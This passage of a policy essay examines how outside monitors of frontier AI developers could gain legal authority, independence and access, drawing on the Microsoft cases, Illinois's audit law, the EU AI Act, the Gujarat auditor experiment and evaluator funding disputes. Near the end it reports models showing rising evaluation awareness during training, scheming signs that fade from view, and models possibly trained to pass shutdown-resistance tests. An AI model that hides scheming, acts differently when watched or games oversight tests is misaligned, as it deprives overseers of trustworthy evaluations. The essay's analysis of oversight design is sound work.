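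One condition requires OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to remain under the nonprofit. The committee may require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may observe the business's board meetings, but may not be a director of the business. On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

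These undertakings are stronger than a charter alone, because shareholders who tried to undo them would risk a fight with two public officials who have investigative powers. However, neither state placed an outside monitor in the company. The committee consists of OpenAI's own nonprofit directors and depends on the company for information. The undertakings also serve only the internal mandate. They protect a charity's mission, in which a future attorney general might take less interest.

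A court order can go further and place monitors inside the company. In 2002 a US federal court approved a settlement of the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The settlement created a technical committee of three software experts. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Committee members could work from offices on Microsoft's campus, interview its staff and read its source code, all at Microsoft's expense.

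Microsoft had agreed to the committee, so no one disputed whether it could be imposed. But once the court entered the judgment, Microsoft could not let the arrangement lapse as it could a contract. The court's oversight ended in 2011, when the judgment expired. Such a monitor requires a lawsuit first, and its work is limited to the conduct at issue in that lawsuit, so it suits a developer that has already done something unlawful better than one that might do something dangerous in the future.

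### Illinois's yearly audit

A statute can require monitoring before anyone has broken a law. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in early July 2026, is the first American law to do this for frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the annual independent audit it requires as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

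Under the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, the developer chooses and pays the auditor (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the law. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

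The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

A developer can change auditors under this system but cannot go without one, which improves on a contract. The auditor still has no power to compel evidence. If a developer withholds a document, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $3 million maximum would be about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Act rules out private lawsuits, so neither an auditor nor a member of the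 public could sue the developer under it.

Under the engrossed text, the audit also does not formally cover whether a developer reports each critical safety incident within the required 72 hours. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which deals with the developer's framework and its public reports, but the reporting duty is in a different section. An auditor might still look at how the framework deals with incidents.

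Illinois cannot join a treaty, because the US Constitution leaves treaties to the federal government, but its audit could still cover an international commitment indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "international standards", and the developer must comply with it. If a developer wrote a clear promise from an international pledge into the framework, the Illinois auditor would have to check whether the developer kept it. The developer could later remove the promise by publishing a new version with its reasons for the change.

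A court could strike down SB 315, or Congress could replace it, and either would remove the state's authority altogether. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal SB 315 by itself, but it also called for a legislative proposal under which Congress would override state laws, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*.

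A federal law might also build on the states' work. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation that proposes "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would adopt recent and pending state laws as national rules. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint appeared alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Such a law could help or hurt a monitor, depending on whether Congress kept Illinois's audit.

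### The trustee that the EU court struck down

If legislatures are slow, a regulator might try to appoint a private monitor under the powers it already has. The European Commission tried this with Microsoft. In 2004 it found that the company had abused its dominant position by withholding technical information that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows, and by tying its media player to Windows. The Commission fined Microsoft about €497 million and ordered it to correct both abuses.

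The Commission also gave Microsoft 30 days to propose a way of monitoring compliance, which had to include an independent trustee. The Commission would appoint the trustee from a list Microsoft supplied, or choose someone else if nobody on the list was suitable. The trustee would issue opinions on whether Microsoft was complying, either on the trustee's own initiative or when the Commission or a third party asked. Microsoft would have to give the trustee access to its documents, premises, employees and source code, and pay all the costs.

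Microsoft challenged this in *Microsoft v Commission* (Case T-201/04). It argued that only the Commission and national competition authorities could investigate companies under EU competition law, and that handing this work to a private individual deprived Microsoft of legal safeguards. It did not object to a technical adviser but thought the Commission should appoint its own.

The Commission agreed that it could not delegate its powers, and denied that it had. It argued that the trustee's access was consensual, because Microsoft could refuse to answer a question and the Commission would then decide whether to use its own powers. The EU General Court (2007) rejected this argument. It found the arrangement compulsory because Microsoft faced periodic penalty payments if it failed to propose a suitable mechanism. The judges also observed that the Commission would not have needed to order a purely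 consensual arrangement.

The court then looked for a legal basis in Regulation 17, the EU competition enforcement law that gave the Commission its powers at the time. The regulation let the Commission demand information and carry out investigations, subject where necessary to review by the courts, but it did not let the Commission pass those powers to someone else. The Commission therefore could not force Microsoft to grant them to a trustee.

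The Commission could lawfully hire an outside expert to advise on technical questions and could show that expert documents it had obtained. But the court held that, with the trustee, the Commission "went far beyond the situation in which it retains its own external expert". The trustee was to be independent of both the Commission and Microsoft, and could start inquiries unprompted. The role had no time limit, and Microsoft's duty to disclose technical information extended to future generations of its products.

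Regulation 17 also did not allow the European Commission to charge a company for the cost of monitoring it. The judges added that enforcement of EU law should not depend on whether the company was willing and able to pay. They annulled the trustee provision to the extent that it required these powers and payments. The Commission quoted the ruling in a later decision. TechRadar's *EC eases back on Microsoft monitoring* reports that the Commission removed the trustee provision and repealed a 2005 decision on how the trustee would be appointed and work.

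The trustee's role exceeded the Commission's powers because of the trustee's independence, initiative, continuing access and interest in future products. This is uncomfortable for anyone designing an AI monitor, because much the same features make an embedded evaluator useful.

The ruling, however, concerned only what one regulation allowed, and the judges did not hold that a private monitor is always unlawful. Companies seeking EU approval for a merger still routinely accept and pay for monitoring trustees as part of commitments they themselves offer. Legislators can also write the missing power into law.

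### What the EU's AI Act adds

For AI models, EU legislators have done part of this. The AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules, including safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* notes. The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

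Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint experts, who must be independent of AI providers, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They resemble the outside adviser that the court accepted in the Microsoft case more than the trustee it rejected, because they work for the Commission on a particular evaluation. The Act gives the Commission no general power to install a self-directed monitor inside a company for years.

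The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation. Under the Act as adopted, these enforcement powers apply from August 2, 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly have delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, and would not have postponed these powers.

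A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with EU law. Charnock and colleagues point to an appendix that requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. The code also requires each signatory to write and follow a safety framework. When the Commission assesses a signatory, it may therefore be checking compliance with both the company's own framework and EU law.

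Of the authorities now in force, the European Commission's comes closest to covering both a developer's own safety commitments and its international obligations. The Commission enforces rules that 27 states share and that bind American developers offering models in Europe. But it is a regulator, it evaluates models only when it has grounds to, and it cannot send officials into a San Francisco office by force. Its power over foreign developers comes from fines and control of access to the European market.

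### American proposals for a standing body

Some American proposals would create a permanent outside monitor, which the EU lacks. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

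FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its authority rests on federal law, which in practice requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and on oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency that reviews its rules and penalties. FINRA can demand records from its members and fine or expel those who refuse, but it cannot subpoena outsiders.

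Even this arrangement has limits similar to those in the Microsoft ruling. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body would otherwise use government power without supervision. An AI version of FINRA would need Congress to name a public agency to review its actions and to require membership, since any member could leave a body that the companies set up themselves.

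Other proposals put the duty directly into federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require developers to host embedded evaluators. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations that do it.

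The second option resembles the Microsoft trustee in that a private body would examine a company for a public purpose, but Congress would have created the role and the government would keep the power to block a release. Amodei's November outline of legislation separates testing and auditing from embedded evaluators and speed limits. A law with all of these could have one monitor check both a company's safety practices and its compliance with a national speed limit. If the limit also implemented an agreement with other countries, the monitor would hold both mandates.

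Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen lists include measurement standards and a duty to fix the defects that testers find. The standards body Rubio-Licht describes would test models before release, but a developer that failed the test would face no consequence unless a law provided one.

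### Authority under an international agreement

A treaty gives a monitor rights against states, so a developer can fairly object that it never signed. In some legal systems a treaty becomes domestic law once the state joins it, but many treaties do not in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that such a treaty creates no enforceable domestic law until Congress passes a statute. Congress passed one for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and that statute covers international inspections of private plants.

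The Microsoft ruling suggests that an AI version of such a statute should explicitly authorize outside monitors, as well as imposing the limit and telling an agency to enforce it. Suppose the law that caps Calder's training runs doesn't mention monitors, and the state's agency orders Calder to give a private monitor free access to its records. Calder could argue, as Microsoft did, that the agency was giving away powers that the legislature had entrusted to it alone. A court outside the EU might reject that argument, but it would be reckless to design a treaty's verification system on the assumption that it would.

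The legislature could avoid the problem in two ways. The first is to keep the investigative powers with a public agency and let the agency bring in the monitor as its expert. This is the legally safer option, and the EU has chosen it. But other member states may not trust a monitor that works for the host government, especially if the developer is a source of national pride or military power.

The alternative is to name the monitor in the statute and give it powers of its own. The law would state which records the monitor may demand, how long its role lasts, whether that role covers future models, and who pays. It would also let the developer challenge a demand in court, since the lack of safeguards was one of Microsoft's main complaints. Such a monitor could be independent of both the company and the host government. Legislators will find this harder to accept, because they would be giving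 compulsory powers over a domestic company to a body their government does not control.

Neither route automatically covers the company's own safety framework. A law that enforces a cap on computation gives the monitor a right to computing records, but no obvious right to see whether staff used a model before it had passed its security tests. The monitor would need a contract or a further clause in the statute for that. A single monitor at Calder might easily end up checking the safety framework under a contract and the computation cap under a statute. If Calder ended the contract, the monitor could stay in the building to check computing records, but it would have to stop reading the security tests.

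Authority that comes from a treaty is the hardest kind for a company to cancel, but a government can still cancel it. Arms control treaties commonly let a state leave after giving notice, which is 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments do not always wait for the notice period to end. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month.

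## Independence from the company and from governments

A monitor is independent of a company or government to the extent that the company or government cannot reward or punish it for what it finds. A monitor without that independence may soften its findings to please someone. This is much harder to notice than North Korea's open expulsion of its inspectors, which showed everyone that the checking had stopped. Under the internal mandate, the public mainly needs to know that the developer cannot reward or punish the monitor for its findings. Under the international mandate, rival governments must trust the monitor too, and they will worry at least as much about its ties to the host state as about its ties to the developer.

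Independence has six parts, and a monitor can lose each of them to a company or to a state.

| Part of independence | How a company could take it away | How a state could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Hires an evaluator with a reputation for leniency | Appoints a loyal body, or vetoes candidates from rival countries |
| Payment | Pays the fee and may not renew it | Cuts the monitor's budget or withholds its dues |
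| Other business | Is also the monitor's customer, supplier or sales partner | Gives the monitor's parent firm large public contracts |
| Tenure and dismissal | Ends the contract after an awkward finding | Forces out the monitor's head |
| Staffing | Offers the monitor's staff jobs, or simply befriends them | Decides who gets a security clearance or a visa |
| Control of the work plan | Agrees only to narrow questions and short visits | Puts some subjects or companies off limits |

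Governments have interfered with the staffing of treaty inspectorates. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the member states voted him out partway through his term. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later found the dismissal unlawful. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval for several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors. Iran's agreement with the agency let it refuse individual inspectors, so it could weaken the team while formally staying within that provision.

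A state can also limit a foreign monitor's work by controlling what companies may show it. The Trump administration temporarily blocked American developers from giving their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It lifted the block about a month after the White House accord, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

Companies have most visibly used their control of the work plan. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but it got four and cut back its assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* compares this with a voluntary standard among evaluators, under which a proper assessment often needs at least 20 days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR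 that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors follow the same pattern. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, has six weeks for its assessment, and the longer follow-on planned for 2027 gives it a reason to stay agreeable to OpenAI. As Zvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if the assessors are entirely honest, their work will not answer this question, which is central to the internal mandate.

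A company could also weaken a monitor by watching it work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders cannot fully trust evaluators who lack privacy from the company. CNA reports that METR's six staff at Anthropic use hardware that the company supplied. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, a company in that position might see which files the evaluators open and prepare its answers before they ask their questions.

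### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep a paid inspector honest comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and waste water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

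The old system's rules included sensible safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Chance put 233 of them in a treatment group, and the other 240 stayed under the old system. The treatment ran for two years and had four parts:

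1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
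4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at some plants in the control group, without telling the auditors to expect them. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, auditors had reported 7% of readings at these plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

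Auditors at plants in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied. The change therefore came from the incentives, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audit visits, the treatment plants were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the decrease was in water pollution, and the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut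 off their power, but it seldom did so to plants just over the limit.

A few very dirty control plants account for part of the drop, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. The fourth change, accuracy pay, seems to have had some effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped when it began. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

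### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer that hires its own evaluator is tempted to choose a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat were when they hired their own auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that changing who pays solves only part of this problem. Duflo and colleagues note that even if a central pool had paid the auditors, plants would still have shopped for lenient ones if they could choose. Anyone who wants a common fund for AI evaluators should therefore also consider who picks the evaluator.

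Back-checks would transfer fairly well to some questions. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's model tests or reread a random tenth of the incident logs. At Calder, two teams could separately add up the computation used in a training run and compare their totals.

Random assignment is harder because there are so few developers and qualified monitors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI developers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole evaluation field has only a few dozen organisations, and far fewer could place a team inside a developer. If three qualified teams rotated among five developers, every team would expect to meet every developer again and might still benefit from a reputation for leniency. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create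 a market for outside verifiers. That could make the draw less predictable, but it would take years.

A new team also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, which is a workable compromise. For AI, two or three years seems wiser because friendships form quickly in a shared office.

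Of these measures, paying for accuracy would work least well for AI evaluations. A second instrument can show within days whether a pollution reading was accurate. If an evaluator concludes that a model is unlikely to turn against its developer, nobody may learn whether this was right until something goes wrong. Paying the evaluator to agree with a second evaluator would mostly reward avoiding disagreement rather than being right.

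One advantage of a small field is that a monitor caught slanting a report would struggle to hide it. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets but doubt it is enough without a regulator. The big credit-rating agencies had reputations to protect before the 2008 financial crisis, yet they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed.

The experiment also tested only independence from companies. The regulator wanted accurate readings and worked with the researchers to get them, so the experiment offers no evidence about a government that would prefer a false report.

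### Accenture and the open letter

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to NPR, Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Even if the evaluators' fee were guaranteed, a damning report could therefore hurt a product that their employer helps to sell.

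More than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter the same day. They called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and set out three minimum conditions, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reproduces:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
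- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The first matters more than it may seem to, because a company can also buy organizations that criticize it. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, but Goodfire turned it down.

The third condition rules out a bonus for a good report, but it would allow a developer to pay a flat yearly fee and hire a different evaluator the next year. The arrangement that failed in Gujarat was similar. None of the three conditions concerns governments, so an evaluator could meet them all and still be unacceptable to a rival state. Accenture has that problem too, since it works for governments as well as businesses.

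In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes part of the criticism, acknowledging that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. It says it is paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, since the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture need not be the only check.

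Anthropic's and Accenture's press releases did not address the conflict posed by their other business. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred back to the press releases.

By October, Anthropic was describing stricter terms. Evaluators should be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture cannot meet the funding condition while Anthropic pays it. Anthropic plans to sort evaluators into three tiers by their access and freedom to publish, which may be meant to accommodate both evaluators it pays and those it doesn't. It would help to label the paid ones as contractors.

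The White House accord calls for independent assessment but does not define independence, the assessor's qualifications or how conflicts of interest should be handled. Desai (2026), who raises this objection in *Schellman CEO*, runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards.

### METR's donors and friends

METR relies on donations and refuses any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In August 2026 it reported raising $71 million in six months. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* lists Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation among METR's funders, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk.

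METR accepts free model access and free tokens, the units developers charge by. It has disclosed that this help, together with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

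David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed, in a post with nearly 5 million views, that Anthropic shares belonging to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund the foundations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these foundations support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it.

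Moskovitz replied that a foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that the shares did not literally go to that organisation. METR has told its critics that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

Even on Bass's account, Anthropic does not pay METR. METR would lose funding only if a donor whose foundation owns Anthropic shares noticed a harsh report, objected to it, and cut off a grant. That gives the donor less leverage than a customer has over a contractor. METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including flaws in how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. Still, a monitor could remove much of the suspicion by publishing each large donor's share of its budget and capping that share.

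The personal ties are a bigger worry, because they can soften a report without anyone intending it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, describes embedded auditors going to staff drinks on Friday nights until they are almost friends with the people they are checking. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

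Few evaluators have no such connections, so a rule requiring that would exclude most of them. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met those they assess. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs skills against possible bias. A stricter policy could at least bar people from evaluating a company where a partner or close friend works.

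Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods to protect a developer's secrets. A cooling-off period that barred evaluators from joining the developer soon after an evaluation would also help independence, since they would have less reason to impress it. Vetting could weaken independence if the developer did it alone and could reject anyone it disliked.

### Who should pay

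Donations have let the leading nonprofits work without being paid by developers, but a permanent monitor needs steadier funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the first members and provide the initial capital.

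A fund like this would stop any one company from punishing a critic by withholding its fee. The companies could still do this together, especially if contributions were voluntary and their own association ran the fund. The Gujarat pool does not show whether a levy would work, because its money came from funds raised for the study, not from the plants.

Compulsory fees would be safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency get most of their money this way, and a nuclear plant or bank cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes an inspector. Even then, companies must not be able to choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that office.

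If taxes paid for the monitor, developers would have no financial leverage over it, but whoever writes the yearly budget would. Fixing the budget for several years would reduce that leverage when the monitor checks a developer's own safety commitments. When it checks international obligations, the member states should share the cost, with a cap on each state's share, so that no single government could close the monitor by refusing to pay.

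### A monitor that the host state staffs and clears

Suppose Calder's host state takes over the monitoring. It hires the staff as civil servants, pays them from taxes, and forbids them to own Calder shares or work for Calder later. Each has a security clearance from the state's intelligence service. Calder has no say in any of this, and the monitor meets every condition in the open letter.

Britain's AI Security Institute resembles this monitor, although it has no power to judge compliance. The institute argues that outside evaluations, including those by governments, often have legitimacy because the evaluator has no conflict of interest, even in choosing which risks to test. That is a fair claim about independence from the companies. But Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in October 2025 the institute's new interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the head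 of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Someone with that background may be very good at protecting secrets and judging cyber risks. Officials in Beijing would still hesitate to accept the institute's word about Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

A state-run monitor would be well placed to check Calder's framework, at least while the government wanted the company to be careful. If ministers thought the country was falling behind others in AI, they might prefer not to hear that Calder had skipped a model's security tests.

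The cap on computation is harder to monitor independently, because both Calder and its host state might gain if Calder secretly exceeded it. A rival government would therefore learn little from a report that Calder had complied. It would believe a report of a violation, since the host state would have had a strong reason to suppress it. But the host state could make such reports rare by withdrawing a troublesome inspector's clearance, and it could cite national security as grounds for not explaining the decision.

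The rival needs some inspectors whom it trusts itself, and more rules about conflicts of interest with Calder would not meet that need. Brazil and Argentina have met it in their nuclear programmes since the early 1990s through a joint agency. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, so neither has to rely on the other's officials.

Calder's host state would reasonably object that a foreign inspector might steal the company's models. It could reserve the security tests for its own cleared staff and admit a mixed team only to check the computing records. It would also need some right to refuse individual members of that team. The agreement should limit the number of refusals and let the rival name each replacement, so that the host state can't keep refusing inspectors until only those it likes are left.

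## Access to the company's systems, staff and records

Calder, its host state and the rival government may all accept an inspector, but the inspector's independence is of little use if Calder provides only a conference room and a polished summary. A monitor's access depends on what it may examine, when it may do so, and who decides.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, divide the evidence into infrastructure, staff and documents. They count models as infrastructure, but models deserve their own category because many outside testers get access to little else.

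| What the monitor examines | Examples | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The released version, a version without safeguards, checkpoints (copies saved during training) | What a model can do and how it tends to behave | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring software, sandboxes, training environments, permission settings, computing records | Whether a safeguard works on the live system | Why staff built it that way, and what they do when an alarm goes off |
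| People | Interviews, questionnaires, meetings, internal messages | Unwritten practices, doubts and workarounds | Whatever people forget or prefer not to mention |
| Documents | Incident reports, test results, board minutes, approval records | What the company decided, when, and on what stated grounds | Anything that nobody wrote down |

A monitor needs several kinds of access because each helps to check the others. A company might write in an incident report that it cut an AI agent's permissions on Monday. The monitor could check this against the permission settings and, if the change wasn't made until Thursday, ask the engineer responsible why it was late.

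Each kind of access also has a drawback. Tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Employees who know that an evaluator can read a messaging channel may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Sharing documents carries a legal risk. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, so a developer's lawyers may hesitate to give a monitor the board minutes.

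### Who chooses the moment

A company that decides case by case when to invite evaluators will tend to invite them when it expects good results. A fixed schedule, such as every three months, removes that choice but gives staff time to prepare. The company and the evaluators can instead agree on events that trigger a visit, such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities. This sends evaluators in when they are most useful, but often only the company knows when such an event has happened, so the evaluators depend on the company to tell them.

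Evaluators choose the day of an unannounced visit. Nuclear safeguards inspectors, American drug inspectors and British food hygiene officers all make such visits. Unannounced visits to an AI developer would be awkward if the evaluators came from outside each time, because the company would need to have vetted them beforehand and have laptops and escorts ready.

Evaluators could visit for a fixed period, which is easy to plan for, but they may run out of time just as they find something. They could instead stay until they have answered an agreed set of questions, though they and the company may then argue about whether the questions have been answered. The fullest arrangement is continuous presence, as in American meat plants, where nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is there throughout.

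A continuous presence works well at AI developers because they keep changing their models, tools and monitoring. It also makes surprise checks easier, since a resident team already has its passes. Apart from the staff it ties up, the main drawback is that evaluators may become too close to the developer, a concern critics have raised about METR. Charnock et al. suggest that evaluators have their findings periodically reviewed by colleagues who are not based at the developer.

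### What a test from outside leaves out

For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had much more access than a customer would get. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and a version without guardrails. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and updated its answers to key questions about risk.

But even perfect test results would not show whether OpenAI's staff had used the model internally before anyone tested it, who approved that use, or what happened to the alerts it triggered. A developer could try to reproduce its internal systems for a remote tester, but the tester would have trouble confirming that the copy matched the original. Tests done only before a public launch also miss any model the company never releases.

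Testers also can't always tell from a finished model how its behavior changed during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model stated in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Signs of scheming can likewise grow during training and then disappear from view, so a tester with only the final version may find nothing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should be allowed to examine a model's internal workings when looking for threats such as deception.

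John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies whether models resist shutdown, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that a model might do well on a test of shutdown resistance because its developer trained it for that test. Only someone with the training data and evaluation logs could tell whether this had happened.

When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For a broader report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A reviewer with this access can ask about gaps in the company's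 argument but still relies on the company for the answers.

### Access parity

Access parity means that evaluators have the same access to the company as an employee who does comparable risk work. Charnock and colleagues suggest two benchmarks: the staff who assess risk internally, and senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. Both sides can then settle many requests with a simple rule that if the company would show a file to its own risk analyst, it should show it to the evaluator.

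What evaluators can see under a promise of access equal to an employee's depends on which employee the agreement names. A company that withholds information from its own risk team could give evaluators the same access as that team and still show them very little. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo Research wants employee-level access to include all useful data, logs and documentation, even where a developer might try to hide unfavourable information.

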